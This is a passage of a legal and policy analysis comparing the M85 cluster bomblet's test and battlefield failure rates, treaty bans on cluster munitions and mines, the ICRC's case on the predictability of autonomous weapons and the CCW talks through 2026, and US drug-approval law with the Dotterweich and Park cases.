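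In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the M85 bomblet's test results with what it left behind in southern Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006. King ran a British bomb-disposal consultancy, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines.

The tests took place in 2006 on a range in the Norwegian mountains. Soldiers fired 192 shells, each holding 49 bomblets, onto a flat field of sand and gravel. Sensors recorded the time and position of each explosion, and a search team looked for duds. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 were duds.

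Nobody outside the Israeli army knew how many shells it had fired in Lebanon, so the researchers estimated the total from the debris. Clearance teams searched on and below the surface for duds, empty shell cases and the burnt-out units that extend a shell's range. The researchers also counted duds that Lebanese soldiers had already removed, if it was possible to establish where each had lain, and one that had killed a goat. They then multiplied the number of shells by 49, the number of submunitions in each. They had enough evidence to calculate a failure rate at three sites.

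| | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian tests | 192 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, site 804 | 4 at most | 196 at most | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These figures leave out shells that failed to open properly, because the researchers wanted to measure the bomblet alone. Three other shells at site 601 Alpha hit the ground unopened or opened too low. With those shells included, a quarter of the bomblets at that site were duds.

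The eight shells are a small, non-random sample, because clearance teams knew about a site only if someone had found duds there. At a true failure rate of 1%, about six shells in ten would leave no duds, and the researchers would never have heard of them. But this bias can't easily explain the result. For the 42 duds at these sites to fit a rate of 1%, Israel would have had to fire about 78 more shells that left no duds. At three other sites, the researchers couldn't calculate a rate but found too many duds for 1% to be plausible.

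The study's sponsors had an interest in the result. Norway's foreign ministry paid for it while Norway was leading the treaty talks, and Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban. But the study publishes the evidence from each site, and the Norwegian army had stockpiled the bomblet and vouched for it. Ynetnews reported that the manufacturer still claimed a rate below 1% and that Israel was switching to the M85 from less reliable American types.

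### Why the tests did not predict the war

The Norwegian tests recorded 104 duds in 9,408 trials, which was enough trials to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions was below about 1.3%. In Lebanon the rate was roughly eight times that limit. More tests on the same range would have made the estimate more precise, but they would not have measured the failure rate under the conditions in Lebanon.

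The way the bomblet arms itself partly explains this. It uses the spin of the shell, and a larger propellant charge spins the shell faster. In the tests, 0.92% of bomblets failed with the smaller charge and 1.47% with the larger. King and colleagues found that some fuses had jammed because one bomblet scraped against the next as it left the shell, and others had lost a locking pin because the small tab holding it had bent. They didn't know which charges the Israeli gunners had used, but armies normally fire this type of shell with a high charge. Israel also has guns with longer barrels than the ones Norway used in its tests, and these allow an even higher charge.

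The backup fuse also contributed less than its supporters supposed. It works only once the bomblet has armed, so it can't help if the arming sequence stops halfway, and it relies on the same detonator as the main fuse. On Norway's hard gravel the main fuse nearly always worked, so the backup was hardly tested. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed it, and it failed in nine of those. Without backup fuses, the failure rate in the tests would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

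Tired gun crews, old ammunition, mud and trees in combat explain less of the gap between 1% and 10% than one might expect, because the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard and the Israeli crews were professionals who were not under fire. King and colleagues therefore expected the M85 to do even worse elsewhere. They list many causes of failure but don't measure how much each contributed, and part of the gap remains unexplained.

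A more realistic test would have been hard to arrange. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty talks by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), recounts that someone asked Dullum at a 2007 meeting why Norway didn't test under battlefield conditions. He replied that doing so regularly would leave Norway with a big problem of unexploded bombs.

Manufacturers could also lower the reported failure rate by changing what counts as a failure. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only duds that had fully armed. Norwegian researchers tested whether unarmed duds were harmless by tumbling 133 of them, of two types, in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 32 did, each destroying its mixer.

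Even a true rate of 1% might not have been acceptable. Israel fired about four million submunitions of all types into southern Lebanon, by UN estimates, and 1% of that would be 40,000 duds. A low official figure can also make soldiers less careful. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch report that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care over where they used the M85.

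The gap between tests and experience appeared again in 2023, when the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells with older submunitions. US officials put the failure rate at no more than 2.35%. Norwegian People's Aid estimated from its clearance work that at least 20% was more realistic for those types (*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*).

### The reversed burden of proof

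Before 2007, anyone who wanted to ban cluster munitions had to prove that the weapons did unacceptable harm. Seven states proposed a ban in 1974 without success. At later talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the 1996 Protocol, supporters of the weapons argued that the general law of war was adequate. Those talks required consensus, so doubt about the evidence favoured the states that had the weapons.

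After the war in Lebanon and another failed conference, Norway opened separate negotiations, known as the Oslo process. In February 2007, 46 states promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" by the end of 2008. They deliberately did not specify which munitions these were. UNIDIR reports that Western European members of NATO, in particular, expected to give up their older stocks and keep newer types such as the M85. Britain coined the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the kind it was willing to give up.

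If the negotiators had divided the weapons in that way, critics would have had to show that each newer type was harmful, probably by counting duds after a war. Campaigners instead proposed what UNIDIR calls "define, ban, then exclude". The treaty would define cluster munitions broadly and ban everything within the definition. A state that wanted to keep a particular type would then have to persuade the others to exclude it.

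UNIDIR says the burden of proof shifted decisively within a year against the states that wanted to keep some of the weapons. The M85 was a major reason for this. At the first Oslo meeting, delegates watched a film of a man walking through a Lebanese field and pointing out one unexploded M85 after another. Countries without cluster munitions, some of which had to live with the duds, were also joining the talks. Dunworth (2020), in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated?*, also concludes that the treaty's definition essentially reversed the burden of proof.

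In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its Article 2(2)(c) leaves out a munition only if it has all of the following features, in order to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from duds:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
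- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The M85 is far from qualifying. Each shell holds 49 submunitions, which weigh less than a third of a kilogram each and cannot detect a target, and their backup fuse uses a burning chemical delay instead of electronics. Docherty could find only three existing weapons that qualified, each with two submunitions: the German SMArt-155, the French and Swedish BONUS, and an American type that was already out of production. The convention also excludes some munitions with other purposes, such as releasing smoke or flares.

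King and colleagues had warned that nobody could reliably check compliance with a 1% limit on failures, and the negotiators instead chose five conditions that an inspector can check by counting, weighing or looking at a design drawing. That makes the rule much easier to apply, but it doesn't show that the permitted weapons are reliable. King and colleagues note that testing enough of these advanced munitions to produce useful statistics would be prohibitively expensive. The limit on the number of submunitions gives some protection. If every submunition in a hundred BONUS shells failed, they would leave 200 duds, whereas a hundred M85 shells would leave about 490 at the failure rate found in Lebanon.

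Like the Ottawa Convention, the Convention on Cluster Munitions requires its members to punish prohibited acts whether or not anyone gets hurt. Someone who makes a cluster shell for a member state's army can't escape punishment by proving that the model never leaves duds.

Neither convention covers ordinary bombs and shells, which can devastate a town even when they all work. In November 2022, more than 80 states, including the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration in Dublin on explosive weapons in populated areas. They committed to adopting policies that help avoid civilian harm, including by "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using such weapons in towns when they expect civilians to be harmed. An army can fall short of this commitment before it has hurt anyone, because the commitment covers planning and training. But the declaration isn't legally binding and sets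 no penalties. The words "as appropriate" leave the decision to each government, so critics still bear the burden of proof.

### Military necessity and the states that left

The armies that keep these weapons have practical reasons. A cluster shell can hit an airfield, or a column of tanks that has moved since the gunners took aim, that a single explosion would probably miss. Mines slow an attacker down and let a small army hold a long border. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* argued that cluster munitions remained useful and that armies could use them responsibly within the laws of war. American officials have argued that an army without cluster munitions would fire more ordinary shells at the same target and might do more damage.

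Docherty replied in 2009 that the weapons were built for Cold War battles against massed armour, and that their usefulness had arguably declined as more fighting took place in cities. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides have used cluster munitions against troops and vehicles in open country, and Russian minefields were a major obstacle to Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. It is now harder to argue that the weapons are obsolete. The case for the bans rests on the harm they do to civilians.

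Landmines and cluster munitions still harm many civilians. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, an annual report by researchers linked to the campaign against mines, counted 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2024. Nine in ten of those whose status was known were civilians. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* recorded 314 casualties from cluster munitions that year, all of them civilians. Both totals are minimums, because many casualties go unrecorded.

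Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. Its government argued that a country should not rule out these weapons while preparing to defend itself against Russia, which uses them and never joined the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study with a *Notice of Re-Release* that cites the withdrawal notice. The charity rejected claims that a submunition can be built with a 1% failure rate in combat.

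The encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty* records that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then began withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention in 2025. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, and Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. In a joint statement in March 2025, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. About 160 states remain in the convention. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

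Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a country that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the convention. Several members objected because the text has no provision for suspension.

The drafters wrote the clause about war to stop a country from leaving just when it most wants the weapon, but it doesn't bind a government that expects a war and leaves early enough. A member that wants to have all kinds of cluster munitions again only has to give notice, even though a state that wanted to keep one kind in 2008 had to convince a conference of 107 states.

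The five states that left the Ottawa Convention are still parties to the 1996 Protocol. If one of them scatters anti-personnel mines along its border, the Protocol allows at most 10% to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. Its officials will have to rely on tests to show that the mines meet those limits, but the Norwegian tests of the M85 were wrong by a factor of about ten.

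## Autonomous weapons: is unpredictability enough to make a weapon unlawful?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors measure things such as heat, shape or speed, and it strikes when the readings match a stored description called a target profile. It need not use AI. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a soldier who buries one doesn't know who will set it off. Close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something to attack, can also meet the definition. It excludes drones that only steer themselves, missiles that lock onto a target somebody has already picked, and software that only recommends targets.

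A soldier who lays a mine at least knows that a footstep will set it off, but someone who activates a weapon controlled by machine learning may not know even what will trigger it. The ICRC has called for new treaty rules since 2021 and set out its legal reasoning in a paper of October 2025. It wants states to expressly prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants them to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the targets, location and duration of use for the rest.

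### What the user has to foresee

A soldier with a rifle judges a particular target at a particular moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC argues that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can judge whether the attack is lawful. The user must be satisfied then that every strike that might follow would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

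Suppose a commander activates a weapon for six hours over a valley to destroy army trucks. Villagers there may be fleeing in trucks of a similar shape, and a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. If the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon, activating it is an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC also considers the attack indiscriminate if the commander doesn't know what else might trigger the weapon, and calls this "tantamount to blind firing". On that view, the commander breaches the law by activating the weapon in ignorance, even if only army trucks drive through the valley.

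An unreliable weapon can still be predictable if its error rate is known. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes one civilian truck in 500 for an army truck. If a commander expects a thousand civilian trucks in a valley, he should expect two wrongful strikes. If he expects five trucks, the chance of any wrongful strike is about 1%. The weapon is equally unreliable in both cases, but because he knows the error rate, he can compare the risks and decide accordingly. If nobody knows the error rate, he can't estimate the risk in either case.

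The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty", not perfect foresight. But it doubts that statistics can provide that certainty for complex swarms, whose members may behave in ways that nobody designed. At best, a commander would have probabilities for the conditions that somebody anticipated. The ICRC concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

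Relying on probabilities can't by itself make a weapon unlawful, since artillery crews rely on them too. The Orkan's firing tables gave a spread of possible landing points, which showed why nobody should have fired it at Zagreb. The conditions of war give the ICRC a better argument. Error rates measured beforehand may not apply when enemies jam sensors, feed them false signals and disguise vehicles. Even without anyone trying to make it fail, the M85 bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in tests.

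### A weapon review, step by step

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Suppose a defence ministry wants a drone that hunts tanks and keeps learning from each flight. A review might go like this:

1. The reviewers describe the weapon and its normal or expected use. Here that is attacking tanks in open country.
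2. They check whether any treaty bans or restricts this kind of weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The drone passes.
3. They ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. It carries an ordinary explosive charge, so it passes again.
4. They ask whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For this they need to know how often it mistakes other things for tanks.
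5. They approve it, reject it or approve it with conditions, such as using it only where there are no civilians.
6. They review it again if a later change alters how it functions or what effects it has.

Learning creates problems at steps 4 and 6. If testers show the drone 3,000 civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one error in a thousand. When the drone adjusts its software in flight the next day, that limit applies only to the earlier version. The ICRC says that states must repeat the review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. But the ministry can't tell whether that has happened without testing the drone again, and if the drone learns in flight, the review would have to take place between one strike and the next.

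The ministry could avoid this by freezing the software before the tests and sending every update through a new review. A frozen system should respond the same way to the same sensor data. However, the reviewers still can't list all the data a war will produce, and they may be unable to explain why the drone mistook a tractor for a tank.

Article 36 doesn't specify what reviewers should do if they cannot reach a conclusion. The ICRC says a reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, so doubt counts against the weapon, as it does under a licensing rule. A ministry that wants the drone could answer that its reviewers found no use that the law clearly prohibits. Each state reviews its own weapons, so the ministry, unlike the maker of a new medicine, doesn't have to convince an outside authority.

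### If a state skips the review

A state that belongs to the Protocol breaks Article 36 if it adopts a new weapon without reviewing it, even if it never uses the weapon and even if a review would have cleared it. The article does not mention harm, and the general law of state responsibility does not require it. The duty therefore applies earlier than Article 51(4), which covers only attacks.

The breach has few practical consequences. Other parties to the Protocol can demand that the state carry out the review, but there is no loss to compensate. Skipping a review is not on the Protocol's list of grave breaches, so the Protocol doesn't require anyone to prosecute the officials responsible. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol warns that a state that neglects the review will be responsible for any wrongful damage that follows, but this warning has little force when the weapon has hurt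 nobody.

Other states may never learn of the breach, because Article 36 does not require governments to publish their reviews. The article also doesn't set a method for reviews, so it is hard to show that a hurried one was inadequate. States outside the Protocol have no duty under Article 36, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires them to review weapons. The United States is outside the Protocol, but its Defense Department has required legal reviews since 1974.

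### Objections to the ICRC's position

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and soldiers. Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that these weapons violate it because a machine cannot tell one from the other. The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2025 that they misread the principle. Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that it binds the people who attack, not their equipment. A gunner can comply with the law by aiming an artillery shell at a barracks, even though the shell cannot recognise a civilian. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also treats the rules on attacks as duties of people. On this reading, a weapon doesn't need to make legal judgements if the person who launches it has good grounds to expect that it will strike only lawful targets.

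The ICRC agrees that the duties fall on people and that a person always makes the decision to launch. But it argues that people cannot carry out those duties with a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. The objection therefore answers critics who want the machine to understand the law, but not the ICRC's argument about the user's knowledge.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, raised a different objection in *Out of the Loop* (2013), based on the distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses of lawful ones. They argued that even an autonomous weapon that could not recognise civilians at all would not be unlawful in itself, because it might be lawful to use it where there are no civilians, such as in a remote desert or on the high seas.

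Much of this disagreement depends on how many lawful uses a weapon needs to be lawful itself. The US manual calls a weapon unlawful in itself only if every use of it would be illegal. The ICRC says that armies must be able to use the weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances. A drone that an army expects to use in both deserts and cities, but that works only in deserts, passes the American test and fails the ICRC's. The army could change the ICRC result by declaring that it will use the drone only in deserts.

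An army can also limit what a weapon does without being able to predict its choices. If a drone can fly only 20 kilometres, and soldiers launch it in the middle of an uninhabited desert 100 kilometres wide, it can't reach a town whatever its software does. This example is a serious problem for the claim that existing law makes every unpredictable weapon unlawful by nature. Unpredictability is a much better reason to call a particular attack unlawful when civilians are within the weapon's reach.

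Even in the desert, such a weapon might attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, whom the law also protects. The ICRC notes that armies have no single agreed gesture of surrender, and that a sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to fire. Confining a weapon to an area without civilians works better for weapons that attack tanks or warships than for those that attack people.

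Other lawyers argue that the duty to take precautions does not require human judgement at the moment of impact. Article 57 is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and gunners can't call back a shell once they have fired it. The ICRC partly agrees, since it also places the legal judgement at activation. But a gunner chooses where the shell will hit, while a loitering weapon may wait hours for a target that nobody has seen.

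The disagreement is sharper over the duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A commander who has lost contact with the weapon can argue that this never became apparent to him and that cancelling was not feasible. In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a crewed aircraft could have done the same job and turned back, the commander may have been required to send it instead.

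Some supporters think the same duty will eventually favour autonomous weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could behave better than soldiers in some situations because they do not panic, take revenge or need to shoot first to save themselves. If an autonomous weapon did kill fewer civilians, a commander with a choice might have to use it. But the commander needs to know the error rates of both options to compare them, and if the weapon cannot be verified, its error rate is unknown.

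### Commanders and developers

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians that nobody meant to attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be no one to blame. The programmers could not foresee what the system would do after it had learned, the commander did not choose the bus, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because in a just war somebody must be responsible for the deaths.

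The argument is weaker if people can be responsible for deploying the weapon as well as for the particular strike. Although the commander did not choose the bus as a target, he chose to activate a weapon whose behavior he could not predict, and he could have known that he could not predict it. He controlled that decision, which was the same whether or not a bus came by, but criminal law only partly covers it.

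In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap, Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examined the mental element of the war crime of attacking civilians. She is concerned with people who knowingly endanger civilians without wanting to hit them. Suppose engineers tell a commander that his drones have a one-in-five chance of attacking a refugee convoy, and he launches them anyway. A court that accepts recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did, could convict him, but he is not guilty under a strict reading of the Rome Statute.

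Accepting recklessness would close only part of the gap. If the engineers had no estimate, the prosecutor would have to prove in some other way that the commander was aware of a substantial risk. An American prosecutor would face the same difficulty with the developer of an unverifiable system. The commander could also point out that his own government's lawyers had reviewed and approved the weapon, but those lawyers did not carry out the attack.

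The people who built the weapon are even harder to hold criminally responsible. They may have finished their work years before the war began, and the Rome Statute punishes those who assist a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A company that sold a drone to make money and hoped it would work properly had no such purpose.

Civil claims against the company may fail as well. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a US Marine who drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea sued its maker. They said he could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A developer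 that cannot measure its weapon's error rate could meet the last condition by telling the government so, leaving the government to decide whether to deploy the weapon.

### War torts

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so it can't avoid responsibility for a strike by blaming the software. But for the state to have acted unlawfully, the strike must also have broken a rule, and many of the rules on attacks depend on what the attacker could reasonably have expected. If a commander took every feasible precaution and the weapon still malfunctioned and killed civilians, the state may not have breached the law.

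Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a remedy in *War Torts* (2016). She noted that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Nobody would then be criminally responsible, even though the event would look like a war crime. She would therefore add civil responsibility to criminal responsibility, and make states strictly liable for serious violations of international humanitarian law (IHL) caused by their autonomous weapons. A claim would not require finding a guilty officer or proving that anyone had been careless. Crootof compares this to the growth of modern tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when machines were injuring people on a new scale.

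The proposal avoids the problem of proving what a commander knew. It also improves on strict liability for companies, because governments are much less likely to be unable to pay damages. A government that expected to pay for every such strike would have a reason to test its weapons better, use them in less populated places, or not use them at all.

But collecting the money would be difficult. States are generally immune from lawsuits in foreign courts over what their armed forces do in war. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. Crootof's rule would therefore need a court or claims commission whose authority states had accepted, and the states that use these weapons most would have the least reason to accept one.

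Crootof's rule also applies only after harm occurs. If an army releases a swarm over a city without being able to predict its behavior, but the swarm loses power and falls into a river without hitting anyone, there is no war tort. The ICRC would call the release an indiscriminate attack as soon as the army activated the swarm. The two proposals can work together, since a ban covers the decision to release the swarm and strict liability compensates victims if states ignore the ban or it fails to prevent an accident.

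### The draft text on predictability

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible rules, which its chair circulated as a "rolling text". *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes measures to "ensure the effects of LAWS can be adequately anticipated and controlled" by the people responsible for their use. States would do this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of strikes. They would also have to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". That would rule out the kind of learning that causes the most trouble in an Article 36 review.

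The draft also stated that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, a position the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Statement on Box V* (2026). That position rules out the machine as a defendant but does not settle how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

By July 2026 the rules were part of a draft report. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 32 of the draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". Other paragraphs called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

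The ICRC endorsed this as a basis for negotiations, although the wording is weaker than its own proposal, which would ban weapons that users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The July draft banned only uses whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as existing law requires, so a government that thinks existing law requires little could accept the paragraph and change nothing. The word "adequately" also lets each government decide how much predictability is enough. The ICRC also objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer included a provision limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

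In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who reports on the talks, thinks the report that the experts adopted that month was heavily watered down, and he blames the United States and Russia. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly's resolutions need only a majority but do not bind states, while a binding treaty through the CCW would require consensus.

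### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Most participating governments said that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Russia argued that those laws already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

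*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

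The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should bind them. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either ban.

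## Medicines and self-driving vehicles: permission before release

A defence ministry reviews its own weapons, but the maker of a new medicine has to satisfy an outside authority before the first sale. Congress introduced that rule in the United States in 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than a hundred people. Britain is now preparing a similar rule for self-driving cars.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

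By 1937 doctors had for some time safely treated streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide tablets and powder. A salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The company then sent out 633 shipments.

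Diethylene glycol can cause kidney failure. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children that autumn, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The company had distributed 240 gallons, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find what remained. One of them recovered a bottle from a patient's grave. They retrieved all but about six gallons, which caused all the deaths.

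No law required Massengill to test the drug or prohibited the sale of a poisonous one. The FDA could seize the bottles only because they were misbranded. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. Ballentine notes that the agency would have had no authority to recover the drug if the company had called it a "solution". A harmless syrup with the same label would have broken the same rule. According to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*, the company paid the maximum fine of $26,000, or about $250 for each death. Its owner said he did not feel that there was "any responsibility on our part".

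A few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The elixir had not been verified but could have been, so a duty to test it would have been enough to prevent the deaths.

### What the Acts of 1938 and 1962 changed

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), a medical history, describes the FDA before the Act as mainly a policing agency that confiscated bad products. Under the Act, a company sent the agency its evidence and could start selling after a waiting period, normally 60 days, unless the agency objected.

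In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better evidence. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation* explains that these required proof that a drug is safe and substantial evidence that it works. Companies also had to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug, so unresolved doubts now kept it off the market.

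It is an offence to ship a new drug between states without approval. A drug is "new" if qualified experts do not generally recognise it as safe and effective for the use on its label, so a drug can be legally new even if it is in fact safe and effective. A company that ships 10,000 bottles of an unapproved heart medicine commits the offence when it ships them, even if every patient who takes the medicine gets better. The penalty clause does not mention injury. In the 1970s, the basic penalty was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximum prison term rose to three years for a second conviction or an intention to defraud or mislead.

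The law allows people to take an unapproved drug in supervised trials, because most of the evidence for approval has to come from patients. Companies usually give the drug to a few dozen volunteers first, then to several hundred patients, and then often to a few thousand.

Even the largest trials cannot rule out rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below one in a thousand. If ten million people later take the drug, 10,000 could still suffer liver failure. The FDA approves such drugs anyway when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it can withdraw approval if later reports are bad. Drug approval has therefore never required a company to verify that rare harms fall below a strict limit.

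Approval through staged trials works because a mistake in an early trial injures only a few people. Some US bills would require similar approval for AI, but a system that could kill thousands of people the first time it failed would be much harder to test in stages.

### Dotterweich and Park

A company may treat a fine as another business expense. When Congress was debating the 1938 Act, a House committee complained that some manufacturers regarded the existing penalties as substantially a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". Prosecutors can also charge the people who run the company.

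Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company. An appeal court overturned his conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments. The majority said that Congress had put the burden on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" because they can at least find out what the law requires, while customers are helpless.

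Justice Murphy wrote in dissent that guilt is personal and that there was no evidence of any on Dotterweich's part. He thought Congress had to say clearly that it meant to punish company officers, and that it had not. The majority declined to define which employees stand in a "responsible relation" and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) involved a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the FDA warned him by letter about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors also found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, along with a gnawed bale of lime Jello. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the building was cleaner but some of the food was still contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial,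 and the jury convicted him on five counts. He paid a $50 fine for each.

The charge did not require anyone to have fallen ill, because food counts as adulterated if a company keeps it in insanitary conditions where it "may have become contaminated with filth". Park argued that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction 6–3, because the Act requires executives to prevent violations as well as correct them, and the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system was failing.

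*Park* allows an executive to argue in defence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, because the Act "does not require that which is objectively impossible". He must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The majority accepted, for the sake of argument, that nobody could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, but said Park might still have been able to deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

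The defence would rarely help an executive whose company ships an unapproved drug. She may be unable to tell whether the drug is safe, but she can check whether the FDA has approved it and stop the shipment if it hasn't. Under a licensing rule, the person in charge can find out whether release is permitted even if the product cannot be verified.

How far the doctrine dispenses with fault is debatable. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the executive knew of the violation or took part in it. But the majority in *Park* said that a "responsible relationship" implies some blameworthiness, and Justice Stewart, writing for the three dissenters, described the majority's test as negligence. He agreed with that test but objected that the trial judge had never explained it to the jury, and had in effect told them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

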